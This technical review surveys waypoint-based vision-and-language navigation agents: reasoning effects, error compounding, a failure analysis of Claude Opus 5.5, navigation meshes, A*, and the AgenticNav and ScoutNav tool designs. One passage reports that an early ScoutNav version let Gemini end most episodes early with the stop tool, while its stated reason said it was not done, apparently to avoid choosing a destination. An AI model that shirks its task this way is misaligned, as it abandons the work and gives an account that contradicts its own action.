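Several 2025 models didn't navigate better when asked to reason step by step before answering, although this often improves a model's results. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it lowered the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 27.5% to 21%. GPT-5 went from 38.5% to 36%, and back to 38.5% when the instructions also told it to reflect on its reasoning, so the effect on GPT-5 may be noise. The researchers found that the models reasoned mainly about the current view, even when told to consider the history and the map.

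Peng and colleagues found that reasoning before acting improved perception and planning in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 but made aiming and navigation worse. They suggest that long reasoning interferes with simple actions. Another possibility is that the model makes spatial mistakes in its reasoning and then acts on them.

Feng and colleagues have evidence for the second explanation. They trained copies of one model on the same routes with different written reasoning attached. The copy trained without reasoning succeeded on 50.6% of R2R-CE episodes, compared with 49.4% for the copy trained on reasoning from the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 55.7% for the copy trained on reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the small model's texts, the researchers found frequent spatial contradictions and reasoning that didn't match the chosen destination.

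After further training, their model did about equally well whether it reasoned at every step (66.8%) or at roughly a quarter of them (66.2%). More reasoning can also help a strong model without navigation training. Claude Fable 5, for example, gained almost 10 points at a higher effort setting. The finding that reasoning hurts navigation therefore applies mainly to weaker or older models, whose reasoning about space is often wrong.

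### How small errors add up

Suppose a route takes 55 actions, close to the average for R2R-CE, and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*. If every action has to be right and the errors are independent, the chance of completing the route is *p* multiplied by itself 55 times:

0.99^55 ≈ 0.58

An agent that is right 99% of the time would thus fail on more than four routes in ten. Now suppose the agent covers the same route by choosing six waypoints and gets each choice right 95% of the time:

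0.95^6 ≈ 0.74

The second agent makes a mistake five times as often per decision but completes more routes, because it makes far fewer decisions. To complete as many routes, the first agent would need to get 99.4% of its actions right. To match Claude Fable 5.1's 83% completion rate, it would need to get 99.7% right.

The assumptions behind this arithmetic, which is the simplest argument for waypoints, don't hold, because an agent that looks again after moving can notice a mistake and correct it. If each action has a 1% chance of being wrong and the agent corrects four errors out of five, each action has only a 0.2% chance of ruining the trip, and the chance of completing 55 actions rises from 58% to 90%. Some systems have an explicit command for going back. *Uni-LaViRA* (2026) illustrates six successful trips, and the agent backtracks in five of them. Those are selected examples, so they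 show that recovery happens but not how often.

Many errors also don't need to be corrected. A missed forward step leaves the agent 0.25 m short, which rarely matters when it may stop anywhere within 3 m of the goal. A missed 15-degree turn is more serious because, unless the agent corrects its heading, it will be about 1.3 m off course after 5 m and 3.1 m after 12 m.

Errors also come in clusters. An agent that enters the wrong corridor may take 40 steps down it, each correct given where the agent believes it is going. Counting these as 40 separate errors would be misleading because they all follow from one bad decision, and making each step more reliable would not have prevented the failure.

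Results on long routes are consistent with this. On routes of 150 to 160 forward steps, or about 39 m, Feng and colleagues report success rates of roughly 40% for their own model and 20% for StreamVLN. Over all of R2R-CE, where a typical route is about 9 m, the rates are 66.2% and 56.9%. If every metre carried the same independent risk of failure, the R2R-CE rates would imply success on only about 17% and 9% of the long routes. Both systems did roughly twice as well as that. The comparison is crude because the long routes probably come mostly from RxR-CE, which has more detailed directions.

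Performance can still collapse when the individual skills are weak. In *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), three language models solved about 31% of mazes of 5 by 5 cells, 10% to 14% at 7 by 7, and almost none at 10 by 10. When asked separately which directions were open, which paths were dead ends and which way the goal lay, they still answered 32% to 67% of questions correctly in 30 by 30 mazes. That is better than guessing but much too unreliable for a route that needs many correct answers in a row.

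### Eighteen failed trips

Zhou and colleagues looked more directly at what goes wrong for a strong model by examining the 18 failures in one run of Claude Opus 5.5 on the 100-episode R2R-CE sample. In separate sessions, Opus 5.5 itself diagnosed each failure from the logs and then checked the diagnosis against the camera images. The check moved two failures to a different category. No person verified the results independently, so the exact counts are provisional.

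| Main cause | Trips | Median distance from goal at the end | Median actions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong landmark or branch | 7 | 10.1 m | 77 |
| Wrong place to stop | 5 | 3.6 m | 73 |
| Runaway search | 4 | 16.3 m | 448 |
| Physical trap | 2 | 7.9 m | 225 |

The most common cause of failure was choosing the wrong landmark. In one museum, the directions mentioned "glass info panes", and the model treated the first glass display case it saw as the landmark. It walked to the end of the case, where the red carpet continued through the next doorway. It then turned back and stopped 9.5 m from the goal, having used only 56 of its 500 actions.

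A runaway search begins when an expected landmark doesn't appear and the agent keeps going instead of reconsidering an earlier choice. On one trip, the model followed a red carpet through six rooms without looking around properly near the start, where the goal was. Partway through, it wrote that it might have gone too far, but it carried on and stopped beside the wrong fire extinguisher.

The five stopping errors were much smaller. All five trips ended between 3.0 and 4.0 m from the goal, so they would have succeeded under a 4 m limit. In one case, the model took a close view of a bar counter as a sign that it had arrived, and stopped 3 cm outside the limit.

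Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model's main weakness is committing early and not backtracking, which they see in the 11 trips with wrong landmarks or runaway searches. In 14 of the 18 failures, the correct alternative was visible at some point, but the model turned back in only three, too late to matter. It ended every trip with its own stop command, so it never ran out of actions.

The model rarely checked another door when it was unsure it had arrived. In 15 of the 18 closing messages, it wrote that it couldn't confirm its arrival. One reads, "I never actually saw a bathroom, so I'm not sure I reached the goal". The model had used 77 actions on that trip, so it had plenty left to go and look.

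It is unclear how much early commitment hurts performance overall, because the review covered only failures. Opus 5.5 may commit just as quickly on successful trips and usually be right. A rule that made it check every alternative could waste time on those trips and introduce new mistakes. Someone would have to review the successful trips in the same way to find out.

Stopping errors and physical obstacles make up a larger share of the failures when RxR-CE is included. Zhou and colleagues count 44 failures of Opus 5.5 across the two benchmarks. In 15 the model chose the wrong target or route, in 15 it stopped in the wrong place, in seven it did not finish its search, and in seven its movement was blocked or it met a similar obstacle.

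### Steps that go nowhere

The movement tool in these tests reports a forward step as executed even if a wall or furniture blocked it. Ten of the 18 failed R2R-CE trips contained unreported blocked steps.

Blocked steps directly caused two of the failed trips, listed as physical traps in the table. In one, the model correctly followed the directions to the open door of the goal room, but the simulated body couldn't cross the threshold. The same view kept recurring between actions 87 and 191, while the tool reported every forward step as executed. In the other, the model spent 150 actions pushing against a closed glass door and a doorway blocked by a sofa. In the remaining eight trips, blocked steps wasted actions or left the agent slightly out of place, but something else was the main cause of failure. Nobody has counted blocked steps in the successful trips, where they may also be common.

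Older models had the same difficulty. Peng and colleagues describe agents that collided repeatedly, failed to adjust, and got stuck in corners. In one HumanCLAW case, the body's legs jam against a low object while the model still issues forward commands. A physical robot may also turn less than the command specifies.

The interface is part of the problem. In the single-room tests of February 2025, the simulator told the agent whether each action had worked. That signal is missing here, but a designer could easily restore it. It would probably have helped on the two trapped trips, although the model would still have needed to find a way through. It would not have helped on the museum trip, where the model had a clear path to the next doorway but turned away.

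## How does a waypoint system use a known map to move the agent?

Claude Opus 5.5 got stuck at the threshold. Software with a map of the walkable floor could have checked for a way through before the model took its first step.

In a waypoint system with a known map, the model picks a place to go, a search program finds a route to it on the map, and a follower program turns the route into primitive actions. The map comes from the simulator, which already needs it to detect collisions and measure distances.

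### Jumping between fixed points

The original Room-to-Room task used the simplest kind of map, a navigation graph. The Matterport3D collection contains panoramic photographs from 10,800 camera positions, and Anderson and colleagues let the agent stand only at those positions. Rendering views from the 3D scans would have allowed free movement, but the scans have gaps, particularly around windows and mirrors, so they chose the more realistic photographs.

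Possible moves were identified by tracing straight lines between camera positions through the 3D scan and checking for obstacles. Connections longer than 5 m were dropped, and each graph was then checked by hand for obstacles that the scan had missed. Each point had 4.1 connections on average.

At each step, the simulator lists the connected points that lie within the agent's current view. The agent picks one and appears there, or stays where it is and turns the camera. A move never fails. *MemVLN* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls this way of moving "teleporting", an accurate term because the agent sees nothing on the way. Many later agents pick a direction in a panorama, and the software moves them to the nearest connected point in that direction.

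Anderson and colleagues didn't consider the graph a serious limitation for high-level tasks, since even a real robot may not need to reconsider its route with every new image. This is a reasonable defence of large movements, but the graph also gives the agent a set of good places to stand, because most of the camera positions have wide views. Krantz and colleagues also found in 2020 that some connections lead through obstacles, such as a closed door, that appear in most of the nearby photographs. Someone had added these connections by hand because a path seemed to exist.

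### The walkable floor as a map

Habitat lets an agent stand anywhere its body fits, so the simulator needs a map of the whole floor, and it uses a navigation mesh. AI Habitat's documentation page *esp::nav::PathFinder class* defines this as a collection of flat convex polygons covering the areas where a particular body can move without obstruction. Neighbouring polygons are connected, so the mesh is also a graph, but its nodes are patches of floor instead of camera positions.

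Habitat builds the mesh with Recast, an open-source toolset that the Unity and Unreal game engines also use. According to Recast Navigation, the program first converts the scene's surfaces into small cubes called voxels and removes those where the body couldn't move. It then divides the remaining area into regions and covers them with polygons.

The mesh depends on the agent's height and radius, the steepest slope it can climb and the highest step it can take. The usual R2R-CE agent is so narrow that its mesh includes gaps a wider robot couldn't enter.

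To plan a route, the software first finds a strip of neighbouring polygons from the start to the goal. It then shortens the route within that strip, as if pulling a string tight, so that it bends only at corners. Recast Navigation's *Introduction* cautions that a mesh is often somewhat less accurate in exchange for speed, so the "shortest path" in a simulator is the shortest one on a slightly simplified floor.

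A designer can build a waypoint interface from a few of Habitat's functions. One picks random walkable points within a given radius, which can serve as candidates for the model to choose from. Another moves a point to the nearest walkable spot, which helps when the model has picked a place on top of a table. A third finds the shortest path between two points if both lie on the same connected piece of floor. If they don't, it reports that there is no path, and the program can prompt the model to choose again.

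### Finding the shortest route

The two best-known search methods work on any graph whose connections have lengths. *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs* (Dijkstra, 1959) described the older one. The algorithm keeps a set of settled points, whose shortest distance from the start is known, and a frontier of points one connection further out. At each step it settles the frontier point nearest the start, then checks whether going through that point gives any of its neighbours a shorter route than the one found so far. It stops when it settles the goal.

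The method works because the first part of a shortest path is itself a shortest path. If the shortest way to the kitchen leads through the hall, the part up to the hall is also the shortest way to the hall.

Dijkstra's algorithm spreads out in all directions, including away from the goal. The A* algorithm wastes less effort by estimating how far each point still is from the goal. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, defined it as a search that always continues from the point *n* with the lowest value of

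f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to *n*, and h(n) is the estimated distance from *n* to the goal. The straight-line distance is a natural estimate because no route can be shorter. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* finds a shortest path whenever h(n) never exceeds the true remaining distance. If h(n) is zero everywhere, A* searches in the same order as Dijkstra's algorithm.

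### One choice in place of 50 actions

This example uses a room of 5 by 5 cells, each 1 m square. The agent starts at the left end of the middle row and the goal is at the right end. A wall fills the middle column except in the top row. The numbers in the table are shortest distances from the start in metres, for an agent that moves between the centres of neighbouring cells and never diagonally.

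| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 | wall | 6 | 7 |
| Row 3 | 0 (start) | 1 | wall | 7 | 8 (goal) |
| Row 4 | 1 | 2 | wall | 8 | 9 |
| Row 5 | 2 | 3 | wall | 9 | 10 |

The goal is 4 m away in a straight line, but the shortest path is 8 m long, going two cells up, four across and two down. Dijkstra's algorithm settles 16 cells, including the start, before it reaches the goal. A* with the straight-line estimate settles at least 14. It saves so little because cells next to the wall have low estimates, so the search goes through all ten cells on the near side before it enters the gap. In an empty room, Dijkstra's algorithm would settle 14 cells before the goal and A* only four.

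The follower then turns the path into primitive actions. AI Habitat's *habitat_sim.nav module* lists one that "greedily fits actions" to the shortest path, with codes for forward, left, right, stop and error. Suppose the agent starts out facing the goal:

1. It turns left 90 degrees (six turns of 15 degrees) and goes 2 m (eight steps of 0.25 m).
2. It turns right 90 degrees (six turns) and goes 4 m (16 steps).
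3. It turns right 90 degrees again (six turns) and goes 2 m (eight steps).

The route takes 32 forward steps and 18 turns, so one waypoint choice replaces 50 primitive actions. The simulator gives the follower the agent's exact position and heading, which prevents errors in counting steps or estimating angles.

The saving is smaller on a navigation mesh, where the agent can move diagonally. If the agent had no width, the shortest path would run straight to the near corner of the wall, along the wall's end, and then straight to the goal. This path is about 5.2 m long and takes roughly 21 steps and nine turns.

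How much planning the model does also depends on which waypoints it may choose. The goal is behind the wall, so a model that can pick only visible places has to find the gap itself and choose at least two waypoints, one at the gap and one at the goal. If it can pick the goal directly, the path search finds the gap instead.

### "Go to the fridge", teleporting and game agents

Software that has a full map can accept much coarser commands. In some household simulations, the model outputs a command such as "go to the fridge", and the program looks up the fridge's location and moves the agent there. AI Habitat has a related action, the *OracleNavCoordAction class*, which computes a path to target coordinates. In this field, an "oracle" is a component that uses privileged information.

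A "go to" command can leave the agent with nothing to search for. If the agent is supposed to find a fridge but can use "go to fridge" from the front door, the program has already done the search. A designer can avoid this by accepting the command only for objects the agent has seen.

AI2-THOR can teleport the agent to a given position if its body fits there, and it can list every grid position the agent can reach. Skipping the walk saves time in a simulation, but the agent gets no images along the way and may miss a door or landmark it will need later.

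Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the game Minecraft, also leaves walking to a pathfinder. Its language model, GPT-4, writes short programs that call Mineflayer, a software library for controlling a Minecraft character. One function finds nearby blocks of a given kind, such as iron ore, and another moves the character to a chosen position, digging through obstacles if needed. The library reads the blocks from the game's data, so it can locate ore behind solid rock. GPT-4 received only text, so Voyager's successes aren't evidence that a model can steer by sight.

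The table compares the facts these interfaces supply. Some reach the model, while others reach only the software that moves the agent. Both kinds make the task easier.

| Interface | Map | Exact position | Arrival | Reachable places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation graph | The agent gets the part around it | Usually available to the agent | Guaranteed | The agent gets a list |
| Waypoint on a navigation mesh | Software only | Software only | Almost certain if a path exists | Only if the designer provides a list |
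| "Go to the fridge" | Software only, including where objects are | Software only | Almost certain if a path exists | Often a list of named objects |
| Teleporting | Software only, to check that the body fits | Software only | Guaranteed and immediate if the place is free | Sometimes a full list |
| Minecraft pathfinder | Blocks that the game has loaded nearby | Available to the model | Likely, but the search can fail | No list, but the model's program can look up targets |

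### What happened without the graph

Krantz and colleagues argued in 2020 that results on navigation graphs overstated progress towards robots that follow directions. One could reply that the missing parts already exist, since mapping software can estimate a robot's position and path planners can take it across a few metres of cluttered floor. They accepted that waypoints might be the proper interface between a system that interprets directions and one that controls movement, but objected that all of these techniques are far from perfect. An agent on a graph never picks a place that the controller fails to reach, so it can't learn to avoid such places.

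Agents that ignore the instructions and walk in a random direction show how much the graph helped. On the graph, such an agent makes five successful moves, turning whenever it can't move forward, and succeeds in 16.3% of episodes in unseen buildings. In Habitat, a similar agent attempts 37 forward steps (9.25 m) but covers only 3.7 m on average because it runs into obstacles, and it succeeds in about 3% of episodes. Krantz and colleagues note that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the graph clearly made it much easier to reach the goal by luck.

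Trained networks, which had a depth sensor as well as a camera, did better but still failed in most episodes. The best one succeeded in 32% of episodes and took 88 actions on average. A simpler network succeeded in 20% of episodes with all its inputs, 17% without the directions and 4% without depth readings. It had apparently learned a lot about getting around without collisions and very little about following directions.

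For a more direct comparison, Krantz and colleagues converted the best network's routes into moves on the graph and scored them on the original task. The network's SPL was 0.21, compared with 0.38 for a graph-based network with a similar design and about 0.47 for the best graph-based system.

The graph explains only part of that gap. The network couldn't learn to complete the routes that are impossible in Habitat, and some of its own routes translated badly into graph moves. Krantz and colleagues estimate that these effects lowered its SPL by about 0.10. Without them, its SPL would be about 0.31, and the gap to the similar network would shrink from 0.17 to 0.07. The similar network also had the advantage of seeing panoramas. The experiment removed the map, the guaranteed moves, the position reading and the panorama all at once, so it can't show which loss mattered most.

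A test on a physical robot came closer to isolating the effect of a known graph. Krantz and colleagues (2021) describe earlier work in which agents trained on graphs navigated a real building. The agents did significantly worse when software had to propose nearby places from sensor readings than when they had a known graph.

These results all come from small networks from 2020 or earlier. The best models of late 2026 do well without a graph, so removing it would probably reduce their performance much less.

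An agent can also make its own map before it follows any instructions. In *Topological Planning with Transformers for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) sent an agent through each building along several exploration routes. It recorded panoramas and joined them into a graph, labelling each connection with one of eight directions and one of three distance ranges. To follow instructions, a network then picked a sequence of points on this graph, and a controller turned them into primitive actions.

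The system outperformed earlier ones that chose actions directly from images, but it had explored the building beforehand, which agents on R2R-CE normally don't do. It also used exact position readings to build the map, but not to follow the directions. This set-up would suit a robot that works in the same building every day.

### Shortest paths as training examples

A simulator with a map can also produce training data easily. It can compute the shortest path to the goal from any position, and the first action on that path serves as the correct answer for a network to imitate.

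The R2R directions describe shortest paths. Anderson and colleagues picked pairs of points, mostly in different rooms, and computed the shortest path between each pair on the graph. They kept the 7,189 paths that were at least 5 m long and took four to six moves, then paid people to write directions for them.

They compared two ways of training on these paths. In the first, the network always stayed on the shortest path and learned to copy the next action, so its training included no views from after a wrong turn. In the second, the network followed its own choices, and the simulator computed the correct next action from wherever it ended up. The second method raised success from 27.1% to 38.6% in the training buildings, but only from 19.6% to 21.8% in new ones. In 2020, Krantz and colleagues used a related method, DAgger, which collects examples from routes that mix the network's own actions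 with correct ones. It raised their simpler network's success in new buildings from 20% to 26%.

However, shortest paths are odd examples to learn from because they depend on knowledge that the agent doesn't have. In the 5-by-5 room, a camera with a 90-degree view that faces the goal shows only wall, because the gap begins exactly where the view ends. The shortest path turns left immediately, whereas a person would probably look both ways before walking. A network that copies this path learns to turn left even though nothing in the image indicates that it should. Written directions may tell the agent to "turn left", but in an object search the agent has only the object's name.

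Human routes tend to be longer than computed ones. People who followed the directions on a third of the R2R test set travelled 11.90 m on average, about 20% more than the 9.93 m average shortest path for the whole set. Some of the extra distance probably comes from people who got lost, but the human tester in Zhou and colleagues' study took longer routes than necessary even on successful trips.

Human routes differ from computed paths in more than distance. Sun, Yang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Isolation* that people hesitate, glance around to explore and start avoiding others early, none of which appears in a computed path. They also cite an analysis of CityNav, a dataset of aerial navigation over cities, in which landmark use was 36.3% on human routes and 24.6% on shortest paths. Of the 12 earlier benchmarks they compare, ten take their routes from an algorithm and only RxR uses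 human ones.

To get more natural examples, Sun and colleagues had people steer simulated robots through 1,779 routes, which averaged 16.7 m and 48.9 seconds, or about a third of a metre per second. They stored the routes as positions and headings over time instead of primitive actions. Their simulator models friction and inertia, so the operators constantly made small corrections that there is no reason to train a network to copy.

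Training on shortest paths probably helps explain why the trained policies of 2026 take such direct routes when they succeed. This is an advantage when the policy recognises the way, but otherwise it may need to look around, a habit it can't learn from shortest paths. Liu and colleagues train on both kinds of data, combining 557,000 human trajectories with 278,000 examples generated by DAgger.

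## How can an agent get waypoints without a map?

A robot entering a building for the first time has no navigation graph or mesh, so it has to work out from camera images where it could go next. Researchers have tried three main approaches: training a network to propose waypoints, letting the VLM point at a spot in the image, and building a map during the trip and taking waypoints from it.

All three rely on depth images, in which each pixel holds the distance to the surface at that spot. A robot measures these distances with a depth camera, while Habitat computes them exactly.

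### Training a network to propose places

The 2021 network by Krantz and colleagues predicts one waypoint at a time. It receives the written directions and 12 pairs of colour and depth images, taken 30 degrees apart. It first picks one of the 12 headings, then adjusts it by up to 15 degrees either way and sets a distance between 0.25 and 4 m. The agent turns and moves there in a straight line without steering around obstacles, so the network has to learn not to choose places behind them.

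The training rewards encourage this. The network gains one point for each metre of progress towards the goal and 2.5 points for a successful stop, and it loses 0.05 points for every 0.25 m of distance to the waypoint it chooses. Choosing a waypoint 2 m away therefore reduces the reward by 0.4 points, even if a wall stops the agent after half a metre. After training, the best version made long moves early in a trip (2.3 m on average in the first quarter) and short ones near the end (0.76 m in the last quarter), where directions tend to be more precise.

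This design leaves no role for a VLM, because one network both proposes the place and chooses it. In *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2022) separated the two jobs. Their waypoint predictor proposes a few places without seeing the directions, and another model chooses among them. Later systems such as Open-Nav and SmartWay use a general-purpose VLM to make that choice.

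The predictor works in four steps:

1. The agent takes 12 colour and 12 depth images, one pair every 30 degrees. Each covers 90 degrees, so neighbouring images overlap.
2. Two ready-trained networks summarise the images, and a small third network compares each view with the ones on either side.
3. A final layer scores 120 directions, 3 degrees apart, at 12 distances from 0.25 to 3 m. The result is a heatmap of 1,440 scores.
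4. Software takes the highest score, discards other high scores close to it so that it doesn't offer the same spot twice, and repeats this until it has at most five places.

The training targets came from the Matterport3D navigation graphs. Hong and colleagues first repaired the graphs by moving points out of furniture and rerouting connections that crossed obstacles. They then marked each point's neighbours on a heatmap and trained the network to reproduce it. The points in a navigation graph tend to lie where a person would have to make a decision, such as in front of a doorway, so the predictor learns to propose useful stopping places that a simple test for free floor wouldn't identify.

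In buildings not used in training, about 80% of the predictor's proposed waypoints were in open space. Another network design put its proposals closer to the graph's points, but only 53% of them were in open space. An agent using the predictor still collided less often, on about 7% of moves, compared with 15% for an agent that picked a direction and always moved 1 m.

Missing waypoints are a more serious problem than blocked ones. Hong and colleagues report that the predictor sometimes offers no waypoint that leads towards the goal, for example at a staircase. Each waypoint is a direction and a distance, with no height. A VLM may recognise the stairs mentioned in its instructions, but it can't take them if they aren't among its five options.

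### What happens when a proposed place is blocked

Hong and colleagues' system converts the chosen waypoint into turns and forward steps, then executes them without first checking the path. Habitat's usual rules let the agent slide along walls, which makes this less risky.

A 2022 competition on RxR-CE, the benchmark with longer routes, turned sliding off. The winning team, An, Wang and colleagues (2022), reported in *1st Place Solutions for RxR-Habitat Vision-and-Language Navigation Competition (CVPR 2022)* that their agent succeeded in 52% of episodes in unseen buildings when it could slide and 21% when it couldn't.

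A simple routine called "tryout" recovered most of the loss, raising success to 48.6% without sliding. The software compares each new image with the previous one. If the two hardly differ, it treats the body as stuck and tries a single forward step in several preset directions until one works, then resumes the remaining movements. The routine needs no map and no training. A similar check could have alerted Claude Opus 5.5 when it got stuck at the threshold.

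The competition also allowed only a forward-facing camera, so the agent had to rotate on the spot to get the 12 views, and those turns counted towards its action limit. An and colleagues removed the colour images from the predictor's input because they found that depth alone generalised better to new buildings. This is plausible because whether a body fits somewhere depends on the shape of the space, not its colours.

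### Pointing at a pixel

A VLM doesn't need a list of options if it can point at the place it wants. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticNav*, built a system around this idea in June 2026. The model receives four colour images that together cover the full circle, a small top-down map of its path and surroundings, and a record of its last six moves with the reasons it gave for them. It has four tools:

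- A depth query returns the distance at any pixels the model selects.
- A recall tool shows an image from an earlier stop.
- A movement tool takes the agent towards a chosen pixel.
- A stop tool ends the trip.

The depth query also returns the minimum, mean and median distance in the 5-by-5-pixel patch around each selected pixel. This helps at edges, where one pixel may fall on a door frame 2 m away and the next on a wall 6 m away in the room behind it. If the distances in the patch vary widely, the model can tell that it has picked such an edge.

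In AgenticNav, the model chooses which tools to use and in what order, so Zhou and colleagues classify it as an agent. They classify SmartWay as a workflow because it queries the VLM at a fixed stage of a set procedure.

In *ScoutNav*, Wang, Xin and colleagues (November 2026) rebuilt AgenticNav's tools for their own system and listed the settings, so we can work through a movement by hand. Each image is 640 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees. Suppose the model picks a spot 160 pixels to the right of the centre, where the depth is 3 m. Depth here means distance straight ahead of the camera, not along the slanted line to the spot. We can ignore height because the movement depends only on where the spot lies on the floor plan.

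1. **Focal length.** Half the image, 320 pixels, covers 45 degrees, so the focal length is 320 / tan 45° = 320 pixels.
2. **Sideways offset.** This is the depth times the pixel offset divided by the focal length: 3 × 160 / 320 = 1.5 m to the right.
3. **Direction and distance.** The spot lies at arctan(1.5 / 3) = 26.6 degrees to the right, and √(3² + 1.5²) = 3.35 m away.
4. **Stopping margin.** The agent stops 0.5 m short of the spot, so it should travel 2.85 m. A single move can't exceed 3 m.
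5. **Obstacle check.** The software looks for obstacles at body height in a strip along that direction, 0.1 m to each side of the centre line and reaching 0.1 m past the stopping point. If the strip is clear, the agent turns and moves.

The agent can't make this move exactly, because it turns in steps of 15 degrees. The nearest available turn is 30 degrees, which is 3.4 degrees too far. Over 2.85 m, that shifts the end point by about 0.17 m, so the agent finishes outside the strip that the software checked. In the worst case, the chosen direction lies halfway between two possible turns, and a 3 m move ends 0.39 m from the intended place.

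The strip is also exactly as wide as the simulated body, which leaves no margin even when the turn is exact, so a move can pass the check and still end against a door frame. ScoutNav ends a move after two forward steps that make no progress, then gives the model new images so it can choose again.

The 0.5 m margin lets the model point at an object, such as a fridge, and stop in front of it. At a doorway, however, a model that points at the threshold stops half a metre short of it, so ScoutNav prompts the model to aim at the floor just beyond the frame.

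### What pointing can miss

The agent can point only to places its cameras can see, so getting round a corner takes at least two choices. The path must also be straight, so if a chair stands between the agent and a sofa, the check rejects the sofa even though walking round the chair would be easy. The check covers only surfaces the cameras can currently see, so it doesn't count a low box hidden behind a table as an obstacle.

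Errors in the measured depth shift the target, but moderate ones may do little harm. Feng and colleagues tested this on their trained pixel-pointing model by multiplying the depth at the chosen pixel by a random factor with a standard deviation of 20%. The model's success rate fell by only 2.8 percentage points. But the test was lenient, because the software moved any target that landed inside a wall or furniture to the nearest free spot, and the rest of the depth image stayed exact. The same errors would probably lower the success rate more in a system that moves in a straight line and has no such correction.

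Pixel pointing is more flexible than a predictor in the number of cameras it can use. On real robots, Li and colleagues ran AgenticNav with either one view or four. SmartWay had to rotate in place to collect the 12 views its predictor was trained to use. AgenticNav still needed depth for every view, and the robots also carried a laser scanner to keep track of their position.

### Dividing the work between two models

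AgenticNav uses a single VLM for everything, which is expensive because every tool call sends the images again. Wang and colleagues measured the cost in their rebuilt version, using Gemini 3.8 Flash. In an average episode, the model made about 49 calls to gather information, which accounted for 78% of the cost, and 11 to move or stop.

ScoutNav gives part of this work to a cheaper local model, called the Scout, which gathers information, while a stronger model, called the Decider, chooses the actions. The Scout is Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that the researchers run on their own server. For the Decider, they tried Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The cheaper model gathers information because mistakes there do less harm. An unnecessary depth query leaves the agent where it was, whereas a bad move changes everything it sees next and a bad stop ends the trip.

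At each decision, the Scout measures distances and retrieves earlier images until it proposes to move or stop. The software discards that proposal and passes control to the Decider, which receives the current images, the map, the recent history and whatever the Scout collected.

The Decider also receives a short text about the floor, which the software computes from the depth images. The text lists the depth at nine floor pixels in each view and how far the agent could walk in each of 12 directions. Wang and colleagues added the text after noticing that the Decider often used up its requests on questions about the floor.

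The Decider may make up to three more requests for information. After that it has to move and can no longer use the stop tool. An early version still offered the tool at that point, and Gemini used it to end 63 of 100 episodes, typically at the second decision and 5.6 m from the goal. One of the reasons it entered for stopping was "I am not done yet, wait don't stop!" The model was evidently using the tool to avoid choosing a place.

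With each of the three Deciders, ScoutNav costs about half as much as a single strong model. With Gemini, the cost falls from 60 to 33 cents per episode. The saving comes from limiting the Decider's requests and giving it a compact summary to start from, not from the local model. When the researchers removed the Scout's information gathering and kept the rest, the cost stayed at 33 cents. Success was 7 points lower without the Scout's measurements, so the Scout may lead to better decisions, but single runs on 100 episodes are too noisy to establish that.

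The limit on requests also has a drawback, because the agent must move once it has used all three. Gemini reached the limit before 71% of its moves, and 31% of these forced moves took it back roughly the way it had come, compared with 12% of its other moves. The average path grew from 15.8 to 19.8 m. In one episode, the agent walked 61.6 m on a 13.9 m route and stopped 3.19 m from the goal, just too far away to count as a success.

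Most of the requests before forced moves were for old images. When Wang and colleagues added the views from the starting point and the previous front view to the summary, and allowed a fourth request, the average path shortened to 16.6 m. The problem also depends on the model. GPT-5.5 made 97% of its decisions without a further request and GPT-6 Astra made 71%, compared with 15% for Gemini.

### Repairing a rejected move

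In AgenticNav, if the check finds an obstacle, the movement tool prompts the model to choose again, which requires another call. In ScoutNav, the Scout first tries to repair the move. It receives the rejected target, the Decider's reason for choosing it and the software's rejection message, then looks for another target within 45 degrees of the original direction.

Wang and colleagues built two versions of this step. In one, the Scout has up to three rounds to pick a new pixel, usually a nearer piece of floor or one further from the obstacle. In the other, the software lists up to three directions it has already checked, and the Scout picks one. These directions are multiples of 15 degrees, so the agent can turn to them exactly, without the rounding error from the worked example. In both versions, the new move must pass the same obstacle check. If the Scout finds nothing, the Decider must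 choose again.

In one successful episode, the directions led through an arched doorway. The Decider pointed into it, but the check found an obstacle after 2.39 m. The Scout picked a reachable spot in the same direction, and the agent continued without calling the Decider again.

Wang and colleagues describe the Scout as choosing how to move but never where to go. That is fair for small corrections, but the Scout can change the direction of a move by up to 45 degrees. At that angle, a 3 m move ends 2.3 m from the original end point, which could be in front of a different door.

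The benefit of the repair is also uncertain. Without it, success fell by 10 points when Gemini was the Decider but rose by 2 points when Qwen3.8-27B filled both roles. Wang and colleagues suggest that the repair matters more with a stronger Decider, whose intended direction is more often worth keeping. These results again come from single runs on 100 episodes.

### Building a map on the way

AgenticNav and ScoutNav keep a map too, but mainly as a picture for the model to consult. In *Bridging the 2D-3D Gap*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) take the waypoints themselves from a map that grows during the trip. They call it a hierarchical semantic-geometric map because it has one layer for free space and obstacles, one for labelled objects and one for waypoints. It takes shape as follows:

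1. The agent takes colour and depth images to the front, left and right. Software places each pixel in 3D with the same geometry as in the worked example, then uses the agent's position and heading to add it to the points from earlier stops.
2. Points above the floor become obstacles, and the remaining floor counts as walkable. Sloping surfaces count as stairs and are walkable too.
3. An object detector labels what the cameras see, and the software enters the labels on the map.
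4. The software spreads points over the walkable floor and drops any where the body would touch an obstacle. It joins points up to 1 m apart if the line between them is clear, which produces a navigation graph of the area seen so far.
5. From the floor currently in view, it selects points about 1 m apart as possible waypoints. It keeps those that are 0.3 to 3 m from the agent, 0.3 to 2 m from the nearest obstacle and reachable on the graph.

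The software draws the waypoints as numbered points on the front image and on a top-down view of the map. The VLM picks a number, turns the agent by 90 or 180 degrees, or marks the current part of the directions as finished. An A* search then finds a route along the graph to the chosen waypoint, so the agent can walk round a table in one move, which a system limited to straight lines can't do.

The geometric steps take very little time. Updating the map took 165 milliseconds, generating the waypoints 130 and finding the route 11, while GPT-5, the VLM in these tests, took 23.8 seconds to answer.

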